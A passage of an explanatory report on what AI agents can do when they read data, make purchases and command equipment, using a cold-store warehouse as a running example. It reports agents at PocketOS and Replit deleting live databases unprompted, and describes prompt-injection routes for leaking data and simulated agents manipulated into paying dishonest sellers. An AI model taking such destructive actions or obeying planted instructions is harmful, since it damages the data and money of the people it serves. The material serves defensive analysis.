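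Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and that users may approve a warning without reading it. Agents at PocketOS and Replit deleted live databases without any attacker prompting them, and an agent that follows the rule could do the same.

### Why combinations matter

The theft that Willison describes requires all three conditions, so the risk a tool adds depends on what the agent already has. A web-browsing tool adds little danger to an agent with no private data, but it can complete the trifecta for one that reads the company's files.

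Contributors to the Model Context Protocol (2026) likewise consider a tool for searching emails neither safe nor dangerous on its own. They cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code. Users routinely connect tools from several suppliers in one session, so the risk depends on the combination, and a supplier that checks only its own tool can't detect it.

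An MCP server can mark a tool as read-only, and some applications then let the agent use it without asking the user. But even an accurately marked tool may contact outside websites, and those requests could carry data out without the user's confirmation. The protocol has a separate mark for tools that interact with the outside world, and a careful developer would have the application check both.

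### Is a read-only agent harmless?

A properly enforced read-only credential guarantees that an agent can't use it to alter the records it reads. The agent can often still do harm, and people who call it harmless usually mean more than the credential guarantees.

An agent without permission to change anything can still leak data through its requests, as in the price page example, or through the display of its answers, as in EchoLeak. It can slow down a small server by sending thousands of requests a minute. It can also do harm through the people who rely on it. If it misreads the temperature log and tells the manager that room B is fine when the compressor has failed, the fish spoils just as it would if the agent had set the temperature too high.

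Bad advice from a software agent may have caused a data exposure at Meta in March 2026. According to hackernoobtips, a tutorial site and a weak source, an internal agent posted wrong advice on a company forum without a person's approval, and the events that followed exposed company and user data to unauthorised employees for about two hours. The agent could post as well as read, but it posted only text, and presumably somebody acted on it.

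*Noninterference*, proposed by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer in 1982, is an exact test for whether a system leaks information. A system passes if people without clearance would see the same outputs whatever the secret inputs were. An agent that reads private records passes if it sends nothing outside, or if it fetches the same ten outside pages every morning regardless of what it has read. It fails if private data influences which page it opens. Choosing one page out of 1,024 can convey up to ten bits of information to anyone who can see the choice, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Limiting an agent to a list of approved pages therefore slows the leak but doesn't necessarily stop it.

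The claim is closest to true for an agent that reads only internal records and reports only to someone who is already allowed to see all of them. The warehouse manager's log-reading assistant could be such an agent. It would give away no secrets and corrupt no records, though its reports could still be wrong.

### What safeguards on reading can do

Many companies sell filters meant to recognise planted instructions. Willison is sceptical of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and writes that in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the chance may be higher if the attacker learns from failures, or lower if the defender blocks the sender after the first few.

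*Scoping* limits a credential to particular records or actions, as Railway's narrower tokens do. If the system enforces the limits, an attacker can't trick the agent into opening a record outside them, which caps the loss. Records inside the limits remain exposed. Copilot could already open only what the employee could, but many office workers can open a great deal. People also tend to set limits for one record or system at a time, so they can easily allow access to the log, the stock list and the delivery calendar without considering what these reveal together.

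*Data minimisation* means collecting, keeping and sharing only what a task needs. The warehouse could give its reporting agent each day's highest temperature instead of the full log. That would hide a guard's brief visit at night if daytime deliveries warm the room more. But an agent that watches for a failing compressor needs frequent readings, so the owner can't always leave out the detail. Fielding recommends removing names, network addresses and similar identifiers from server logs once nobody needs them for security or auditing. Thieves can't take data that the company no longer has, but other people may still hold copies, and someone may still be able to draw inferences from the remaining records.

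Blocking outbound channels is the most direct defence against data theft. Willison lists leaks that researchers found in more than a dozen products between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route out. Such repairs are therefore practical, but an unknown number of routes may remain undiscovered. The MCP contributors recommend network controls or a sandbox to anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

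Blocking an agent's outbound channel doesn't stop planted instructions from reaching the agent, which may then give its user false answers. It also doesn't stop the agent from showing one employee records that only another should see. Complete blocking is also difficult when systems have to exchange anything. The US Naval Research Laboratory built a device called the Pump to pass data from less secret military networks to more secret ones, and never back. For delivery to be reliable, the more secret network has to acknowledge what it receives, and a malicious program there could leak information through the timing of those acknowledgements. The laboratory's engineers made the timing partly random, which limits the leak but doesn't eliminate it.

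## Transacting: when an agent's act binds someone

The warehouse agent's haddock orders bind the company because the company agreed beforehand with Northern Fish that they would. Many buyers and sellers have no such agreement, so whether anyone has to pay depends on contract law, which judges developed for dealings between people.

### Offer, acceptance and authority

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance. An offer is a proposal definite enough that the other side can close the deal by agreeing to it, and that agreement is the acceptance. In English law, among others, a price in an online shop is usually only an invitation to make an offer. The buyer makes the offer by placing an order, and the shop accepts by confirming it. The warehouse company therefore owes nothing for the haddock until Northern Fish's system confirms the order, perhaps half a second after the company's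 agent sends it.

Judges generally go by what each side's words and conduct would mean to a reasonable person in the other's position, rather than what either side privately thought. This makes orders from software easier to handle, because a judge can interpret an order without attributing intentions to the program.

Authority causes more trouble. Suppose the company tells an employee to spend no more than £5,000, and the employee orders £50,000 of prawns. If the company gave the supplier good reason to think the employee was allowed to place such orders, for instance by paying for several similar orders before, the company usually has to pay. Lawyers call this *apparent authority*. If the company doesn't have to pay, the supplier can sometimes sue the employee instead.

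In law, though, an "agent" is a person who acts for someone else, and software is not a person. It can't hold authority, be dismissed or pay damages. Lawmakers have therefore mostly relied on *attribution*, linking what the software did to a person or company so that the ordinary rules apply to that person or company.

### The Model Law on Automated Contracting

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws for countries to adopt, completed its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and has published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The law covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review each action, including systems that may respond differently to the same input, as language models often do.

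Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what the software did. It can still refuse for another reason, such as fraud. The drafters avoided the word "decision" in this article because it might imply that software has a will of its own.

Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if that person knew nothing about the particular order. In doubtful cases, UNCITRAL suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited and how the parties had dealt with each other before.

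This rule is useful because few companies build their own agents. The warehouse's model may come from one firm and its ordering software from another, and neither firm is buying the haddock. In its earlier texts, UNCITRAL assumed that the parties, or people working for them, programmed or operated the systems. The new Model Law allows for systems that outsiders run and users can barely control, and it still attributes the order to the user. The user may have a claim against the software supplier, but the Model Law leaves that to other rules.

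Attribution is also separate from *authentication*, which means checking that a message came from the person it appears to come from. If a thief steals the company's password and orders fish, the dispute is about who sent the order, which article 7 doesn't resolve.

A user can't avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. Article 8 prevents the other side from relying on an action, but only if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The article covers programming errors, transmission errors and interference by outsiders, as well as the unpredictability of AI. It might therefore apply to an order that a stranger triggered by planting instructions in an email, although a user who had ignored warnings about prompt injection would find it harder to argue that the order was unforeseeable.

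Article 8 is optional. The prevailing view among the drafters was that existing contract law could deal with surprises and that a special rule might interfere with it, but some thought the rule would help certain countries.

The Model Law binds nobody until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL's earlier Model Law on Electronic Commerce, from 1996, had become law in over 90 countries by 2024. According to *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, a Commonwealth model law is meant to help member countries adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts, including the Model Law. UNCITRAL keeps a status table of enactments for each text, but a company should also check its own country's statute, because a country can adopt the Model Law without article 8.

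### An order for 4,000 pallets

Suppose the warehouse usually orders 40 pallets of haddock at £2,000 each, or £80,000 in total. One night the agent misses the decimal point in "40.00" and orders 4,000 pallets, which would cost £8 million. Northern Fish's system confirms the order automatically, and nobody at either firm sees it until morning.

In a country that had adopted the whole Model Law, the company couldn't use the fact that nobody checked the order to argue that there was no contract. It also couldn't blame the agent, because the firms' agreement attributes every order from the account to the company. Even without the agreement, the order would be attributed to the company because it uses the agent to buy fish. The company would have to rely on article 8.

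The first condition depends on what the company could reasonably have expected, so a manager's honest surprise is not enough to meet it. The company has a good case here, because it has never ordered more than 60 pallets and the building holds only 1,500. Its case would be weaker if the agent had made the same mistake in a trial last month, or if the agent's manual warned that it sometimes misreads quantities.

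For the second condition, UNCITRAL asks what a reasonable person in Northern Fish's situation would have known. A clerk who saw an order for 100 times the usual amount would probably have phoned to check, but no clerk saw this one. If the reasonable person reads the orders, Northern Fish should have noticed the mistake. If that person runs a busy automatic system and sees only a daily total, the answer is less clear. The wording doesn't settle which reading is right, but the first seems fairer, because otherwise a supplier could benefit from making sure that nobody looks at the orders.

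The size of the mistake matters a lot. If the agent had ordered 80 pallets, Northern Fish would have had no reason to suspect anything, and the company would owe £160,000 for twice the fish it wanted. Northern Fish might not have suspected an order for 400 either, especially just before Christmas. A new supplier, with no earlier orders to compare, might assume that even an order for 4,000 came from a supermarket chain. Article 8 therefore protects a company mainly against absurd errors, and the company will still have to pay for plausible ones.

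The two firms can also agree to exclude article 8. A clause that made all orders from the account final would probably leave the company with the whole bill. If the article applies, it only stops Northern Fish from enforcing the order for 4,000. It doesn't turn that order into one for 40, so the company may still need to buy some fish.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Without article 8, the company would have to rely on older rules on mistake. In English law and the systems that grew out of it, a contract may be void if one side made a fundamental mistake about its terms and the other side knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered how to apply this rule to software.

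Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program placed many of the orders there. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut that program off from outside prices, and it stopped placing new orders. The exchange's software then began closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, matching them with orders from B2C2, a trading firm. When B2C2's program had too little market data, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the going rate. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

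The court ruled four to one for B2C2 on the contract claim. Because the programs only followed fixed rules, the majority examined what B2C2's programmer had known from writing the software up to the time of the trades. The programmer had set the fallback price as a precaution and did not know that anyone would trade at it by mistake. Jonathan Mance dissented, reasoning that any honest trader who saw those prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

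Under the majority's approach, the warehouse company would probably lose the dispute over the 4,000 pallets unless someone at Northern Fish had noticed the error. Whoever programmed the supplier's confirmations presumably never considered such an error. Article 8 is more favorable to the company because it also covers what the supplier should have known.

The majority's approach is also hard to extend to language models. B2C2's program followed its programmed rules, so its programmer's thoughts were some guide to its actions. But the people who train or install a language model don't foresee each order it will place. While drafting the Model Law, UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a party's state of mind from how its system was designed and how the party used it, but dropped the idea and left the matter to judges.

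### Electronic agents in American and European rules

American lawmakers dealt with contracts between programs a quarter of a century before the Model Law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) dates from 1999, and nearly every state has adopted it. Under Section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. An electronic agent and a person can also form one, for example when someone clicks a button knowing that this will make the shop's software complete the sale. Both rules appear in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* and the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*.

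E-SIGN, a federal law passed in 2000, protects contracts made with electronic agents as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person being bound. It doesn't specify when an action is attributable. UETA applies only where both parties have agreed to deal electronically, as the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* points out.

UETA also lets a person undo some errors made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave the person no chance to prevent or correct them. A shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a site without a confirmation page may be able to cancel the order. It is unclear whether this helps a shopper whose own AI agent typed the 11, because the provision refers to an error by the individual and its drafters were thinking of people who shop for themselves.

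The newest European proposal concentrates on consumers. It is a set of model rules on digital assistants from the European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for legal reform. The institute's fellows adopted the rules on 15 April 2025 (European Law Institute, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). The rules are recommendations to lawmakers and don't bind anyone by themselves. They cover both the contract under which a consumer obtains an assistant and the contracts made using it (European Law Institute, *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, 2025). The Model Law doesn't cover the contract for obtaining the assistant, though that contract may matter most to a consumer whose assistant is faulty.

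Teresa Rodriguez de las Heras, one of the four professors who led the project, lists twelve guiding principles in her slides on automated decision-making (2025). They include attributing decisions to someone, disclosing that a decision is automated, and allocating the risks to the operator. Allocating risks to the operator could lead to a different result from the Model Law if the operator and the user are different people, because UNCITRAL deliberately attributes actions to the user, whether or not that user also operates the system.

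### A chatbot's promise and a shopping browser

Companies can also incur costs through what their software tells customers. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a dispute over advice from the airline's website chatbot. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid full price, flew and applied for the difference, which Air Canada refused to pay.

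Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page more than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given false information on which Moffatt relied. It did not hold that the chatbot had made a new contract. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, so the case is better evidence of how judges may react to the "separate entity" argument than of what the law requires elsewhere.

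*Amazon v Perplexity* (2026) concerned whether a shopping assistant could use Amazon's site without Amazon's permission, not who has to pay for purchases. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the assistant from Amazon's systems while the case continued.

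The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the injunction on 4 August. The federal act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took this to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the facts before the court, the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the act could make it a crime for people to send an agent to their own accounts. On 10 September the same court rejected Amazon's further attempt to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

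Perplexity had compared the assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described it as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The judges relied on the route the data took and didn't choose between these descriptions (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). An agent that contacted Amazon directly from its developer's servers might therefore get a different result. *Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) makes this point when it advises developers to pay attention to how they build their products. An agent with more autonomy might also get a different result.

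The judges considered only who "accesses" a computer under two hacking laws, and only to estimate whether Amazon was likely to win. They did not decide whether users must pay for whatever their agents buy. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that the opinion expressly leaves other claims open, including claims under Amazon's terms of service. The ruling and the Model Law do share the idea that software is a tool and that the law should look for the person using it.

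Amazon also complained that Comet identified itself as Google Chrome, which made the assistant hard to tell from a human visitor. The judges didn't need to resolve this, but it could matter in a dispute over a mistaken order. A seller who can't tell that software placed an order has less reason to suspect a software error, even if the quantity looks odd.

### One payment from start to finish

Suppose the warehouse agent uses a company card to buy £600 of pallet labels from an online shop.

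The payment begins with authentication, in which the shop or the bank checks that the request comes from someone entitled to use the card, perhaps by sending a code to the manager's phone. If the company has stored the card with the shop and the agent is logged in, there may be no code. A successful check confirms that the right account is paying, but not that the company wanted labels.

The next step is *authorisation*. The bank that issued the card checks that the card is valid, that enough credit remains and that the payment doesn't look like fraud. If the bank approves the payment, it reserves the £600. Bankers use "authorisation" only for this approval, so a payment can be authorised in their sense even if the company had told its agent not to buy anything.

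*Settlement* follows, usually within a few days, when the card issuer sends the money to the shop's bank. How *reversal* works depends on timing. Before settlement, the shop can usually cancel the payment. Afterwards, the shop can give a refund, or the company can dispute the charge and ask its bank to recover the money, which card companies call a *chargeback*. A bank transfer is generally harder to recover because the recipient may already have moved the money. A cryptocurrency payment is harder still because usually no bank can reverse it.

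A bank applies a spending cap when it decides whether to authorise a payment. If the company's card has a £500 limit per purchase, the bank refuses the payment for the labels whatever the agent has read or misunderstood. The agent could still make ten purchases of £490, so a careful owner would also set a monthly limit. But a cap on payments doesn't limit debts. The haddock order goes on the company's account with Northern Fish, and the £8 million debt arises before anyone asks a bank to pay. To prevent it, the company needs a limit in the ordering tool, such as a check on the server that rejects any order above 60 pallets.

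Signed mandates apply earlier and give the seller more information. They are part of the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced with more than 60 other organisations in September 2025. A mandate is a digital record of what the shopper has approved, cryptographically signed so that any later change can be detected. A shopper who is present signs a *cart mandate*, which lists the exact items and the price. If the agent will buy later on its own, the shopper signs an *intent mandate* in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price. A separate *payment mandate* shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether a person was present.

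Suppose the warehouse manager had signed an intent mandate for up to 50 pallets of haddock at no more than £110,000. The order for 4,000 would not have matched it, and Northern Fish's system could have refused it automatically. If the system had confirmed the order anyway, Northern Fish could hardly have denied that it should have known about the mistake, as the second condition of article 8 requires. The mandate would not have helped if the agent had bought 50 pallets of poor-quality fish, or had followed an instruction planted by a stranger to choose a more expensive supplier within the limits.

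Human confirmation is most useful just before the order, while the buyer can still back out without owing anything. A manager who sees "4,000 pallets, £8,000,000" will probably stop it. Confirmation at the payment stage comes too late to prevent the debt, though it may keep the money in the company's account while the two firms argue. Meta's travel assistant puts the check before the order by asking for confirmation of each booking.

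### Who bears the loss

Between buyer and seller, the buyer normally pays. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business that uses an automated system for trade bears the risk of what the system does. A private instruction to the agent rarely changes this, because the seller hasn't seen it. If the company told its agent never to order more than 50 pallets and the agent ordered 80, Northern Fish can still ask for payment.

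The company could try to recover the loss from the firm that supplied the agent, but software contracts often limit such claims to a modest sum, and the company would have to show that the supplier was at fault. It would also need records of what the user asked and what the agent did. These may be split between the user's computer and the developer's servers, as ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit vacates Amazon injunction; AI agent logs emerge as eDiscovery issue* explains. The developer may delete its part on its own schedule, before anyone knows there will be a dispute, so a company that lets an agent spend money would be wise to keep its own copy of the records.

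US rules limit what consumers lose when someone makes an electronic payment from their account without authority, but this protection fits agents poorly. It generally doesn't apply if the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made the payment, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorized. If a shopper gives an agent a debit card number and a $200 limit, and the agent spends $2,000, the shopper can argue that this exception doesn't apply because the agent isn't a person. The bank can reply that the agent is only the shopper's tool, so the shopper made the payment. Neither argument is obviously wrong, and the people who wrote the rules were not thinking of software that might ignore a budget.

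The Ninth Circuit's reasoning may also bring users into some disputes, because a shop that objects to agents may pursue its customers if they are the ones who access its site. ComplexDiscovery attributes this possibility to the technology writer Mike Masnick. Ropes & Gray list several questions the ruling left open, including whether the distinction between a tool and a person will last as agents become more autonomous, and whether Congress will rewrite the law. Amazon's case went back to the district court without a final decision.

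### How well agents buy and sell

These rules matter more if agents often make bad deals, and they made plenty in early trials. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, dealt with customers over the chat program Slack and asked people to do the physical work.

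Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests but lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to send money to an account it had invented. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. No spending cap would catch an error like the invented account, because the customers were the ones paying.

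In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase, which used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and better tools for research and stock-keeping. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive still approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic credited the improvement less to the chief executive than to simple procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

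Some of the remaining errors concerned the law. Claudius was willing to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions to buy in January, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. An agent can evidently learn to run a shop competently before it can recognise a contract it should not make. The customers were Anthropic staff, many of whom enjoyed trying to trick the shop, so the results probably overstate how often ordinary customers would succeed.

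Microsoft studied whole markets in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal and colleagues. The researchers simulated 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent, in markets for restaurant meals and home repairs. The customers' agents searched for suitable businesses, compared their proposals and paid. No real money was involved, which let the researchers calculate how good each purchase was for the customer.

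The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool showed them the right businesses, but did worse with realistic search. Agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, so a fast reply gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as better quality did. In a real market, that would reward businesses for answering quickly and discourage them from improving what they sell. Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the agents, using tactics that ranged from fake awards to planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of them, while GPT-4o and two smaller models sent every payment to the dishonest businesses under the strongest attacks. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the differences between them are more informative than the failure rates.

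A later Anthropic trial, *Project Deal* (2026), used real goods. Claude agents bought and sold possessions for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, and agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People whose agents ran on the stronger of two models got better prices on average, but those with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Article 8, a spending cap or a signed mandate would not help a buyer in that position, because the agent made no obvious error and stayed within its instructions but bargained badly.

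Consumers can now use agents that make purchases. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, buy things through the accounts a user connects, so what they can buy depends mainly on those accounts. A Dot connected to a grocery account can buy groceries, and one connected to a company's account with a supplier may be able to incur debts for the company. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month. CNA reported Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the company's competing agent, Muse, had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada by late October.

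## Physical actuation: commanding equipment

When the warehouse agent changes the set point for room B, the refrigeration equipment adjusts automatically. Engineers call this a *control loop*. What an agent can do to a room or a robot depends on where in the loop its commands arrive.

### The control loop

A *sensor* in room B measures the air temperature, say −19 °C. The *controller* compares this reading with the set point of −20 °C. The room is one degree too warm, so the controller switches on the compressor, which is the *actuator*, the part of the loop that changes the physical world. As the compressor pumps heat out, the sensor keeps sending the controller new readings, which are the *feedback*. The controller switches the compressor off at −21 °C and leaves it off until the air warms to −19 °C. Without this two-degree gap, the compressor would start and stop every few moments and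 soon wear out.

Feedback lets the controller correct for events it cannot detect. If a driver leaves the door open, the air warms and the compressor runs for longer, even though the loop has no door sensor. A timer that ran the compressor for 20 minutes every hour would keep the temperature right only on an average day.

Language models also do worse without feedback. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes tests of language models on simulated robots. When the testers stopped reporting how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. In another test, the model managed to put a block in a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier moves, but in only two without one. When it failed, it kept trying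 the same movement.

*Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines its subject as systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. In the warehouse, only the controller works continuously. The agent runs a slower loop around it, perhaps reading the log once an hour and choosing a new set point for the controller to reach.

### Four powers that people call control

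People may say that software "controls" a building when it has any of four quite different powers.

- *Seeing a reading.* The agent knows that room B is at −19 °C but can't change anything there.
- *Advising an operator.* The agent recommends −22 °C, and a person decides whether to turn the dial. The temperature is within the agent's mediated reach.
- *Changing a set point within limits.* The agent picks any target from −25 to −18 °C, and the controller works the compressor.
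- *Driving an actuator directly.* The agent switches the compressor on and off itself, without the controller's comparison of reading and target.

Only changing a set point and driving an actuator count as actuation. They differ most when something goes wrong with the agent. If an agent that chooses set points loses its connection for a week, the controller holds the last set point, but if an agent that drives the compressor directly loses its connection while the compressor is off, the room warms. Direct control can also bypass protections built into the controller, such as a minimum wait before the compressor restarts.

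An agent that drives an actuator must also keep up with the equipment. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes experiments with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. In one, Astra chose where a robot arm's gripper should go, and ordinary software worked out how to turn each joint. The arm put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. In another experiment, Astra tried to control a walking four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second, which left 20 milliseconds for each. Astra was too slow, and the run lasted five seconds.

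The gripper's target position is a set point, much as −20 °C is the set point for room B. The protection the lower layer gives depends on its limits. If the refrigeration controller accepts any target up to 30 °C, an agent that can only change set points can spoil the fish as thoroughly as one that controls the compressor directly.

### What stands between a command and harm

If the agent sent the bad command from the earlier example, a set point of 4 °C for room B, a *range limit* would reject it because the value is outside the permitted band. Range limits are easy to implement and catch large errors, but they usually check one value at a time. An agent that alternated between −25 °C and −18 °C every few minutes would stay within the band but could still wear out the compressor, unless another rule limited how often the set point may change.

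An *interlock* prevents equipment from entering a dangerous state, regardless of the commands it receives. For example, the door switch on a microwave oven cuts the power when the door opens. The warehouse could install a second thermostat that starts the compressor whenever the air in room B rises above −16 °C. This would work whether the agent, a technician or a faulty controller had caused the warming, but not if the compressor had broken down.

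In refineries and chemical plants, engineers often put the most important interlocks in a *separate safety system* with its own sensors, controller and shut-off valves. This makes it less likely that one fault will disable both the normal controls and the interlock. Suppose the agent sends a harmful set point twice a year, and the second thermostat fails to act on one occasion in 100. If the failures are independent, the company loses a room of fish 2 × 1/100 = 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. But if both devices share one sensor, and that sensor sticks at −20 °C, both will leave the compressor off. The failures are then not independent, and the calculation underestimates the risk. It also underestimates the risk if the agent's credential lets it change the interlock's threshold.

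IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, grades them by how rarely they fail when needed. For systems that seldom have to act, the lowest grade requires fewer than one failure in ten demands, and the highest requires fewer than one in 10,000. The separation between safety systems and other systems also has to withstand attackers. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant installed malicious software, later named Triton, on the safety controllers.

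*Manual override* lets a person take over from the software, for instance with an emergency stop button or a switch that returns a cooling system to local control. It works only if someone notices the problem, knows what to do and gets there in time. How much time they have depends on the physics of the process.

### Hours in the warehouse, seconds with a robot

When the cooling stops, heat leaks into the store at a rate roughly proportional to the difference between the outside and inside temperatures. The store therefore warms fastest at the start, and its temperature after t hours is

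T(t) = T_out − (T_out − T_0)e^(−t/τ).

Here T_out is the temperature outside and T_0 is the temperature inside when the cooling stops. The *time constant*, τ (tau), is the number of hours it takes for the temperature difference between inside and outside to shrink by about 63%. Thick insulation and a large mass of frozen stock make τ longer.

Suppose it is 25 °C outside and −20 °C inside, and τ is 60 hours, a figure invented for this example. Then

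T(t) = 25 − 45e^(−t/60).

The store reaches −15 °C when 45e^(−t/60) = 40, so t = 60 × ln(45/40), or about 7.1 hours. It passes −18 °C after 2.7 hours and reaches 0 °C after about 35 hours. If the agent sends its bad set point at 10 p.m., an alarm set to −18 °C will sound at about 12:45 a.m. Someone then has a little over four hours to restore the cooling before the store reaches −15 °C.

The formula uses one temperature for the air and the fish, but the air warms first, so the alarm may sound while the fish is still colder than the sensor reading. The formula also leaves out the heat that ice absorbs as it melts, which slows the final thaw. An open door or a half-empty store would shorten the delay. With a τ of 20 hours, the store would reach −15 °C in 2.4 hours. Even seven hours may be too short if the alarm goes to a phone that nobody answers over a holiday weekend.

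Other equipment leaves hardly any time to intervene. In an experiment in August 2025, Anthropic staff told a four-legged robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds. They had overlooked a table less than five metres away, where another team was sitting. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the organiser, who was standing close enough to intervene, grabbed the robot and switched it off before it damaged anything.

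The warehouse takes about 5,000 times as long to warm to −15 °C as that command took to run. A manager has time to investigate a cold store by phone, but a fast robot needs automatic protection, such as a sensor that stops the motors when an obstacle is near. Approving each command in advance would have helped the Anthropic teams only if the approver had checked whether the table was less than five metres away.

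### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston for six months to lower the cost of making proteins outside living cells. The proteins are made in a mixture of DNA, the contents of broken-up bacteria, and chemicals that supply energy and building blocks. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the project in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

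GPT-5 designed experiments for plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures, plus control samples. A checking program rejected designs that broke its rules, such as those on layout, available chemicals and permitted volumes. Ginkgo's software turned each accepted design into instructions for the machines, which filled the wells, incubated the plates and measured the protein. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round.

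After six rounds, covering 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates, the best mixture made a standard test protein for $422 a gram. That was 40% less than the best published result of $698, and the yield per litre was 27% higher.

GPT-5 could change set points within limits. It chose what went into each well, but it couldn't decide how a robotic arm moved or rewrite the machines' procedures, which Ginkgo's staff had written. People also prepared the chemicals, loaded and unloaded the machines, and bought some of the extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. Staff then tested the best mixtures by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tests. An outside agent might buy similar work, which would be a transaction.

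The 40% saving can't be credited to GPT-5 alone. Before the fourth round, staff improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, more detailed results and the paper describing the previous record. Performance then jumped, and the project could not separate the effects of these changes.

Range limits can catch some errors but not others. Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in only two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 reduced a required ingredient to make room for others, and the total volume exceeded the intended 20 microlitres. The checking program had no rule against this, so the researchers added one. In the other, a unit conversion mistake left only two sugars in each well. Every volume was within the machines' limits, but the plate made no protein. The researchers had asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail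 the checks, so the low error rate is for the model and checker combined. A flawed plate wasted little more than chemicals and machine time, but the same error rate would be much more worrying in a factory that handles explosive gas.

### Project Fetch and its sequel

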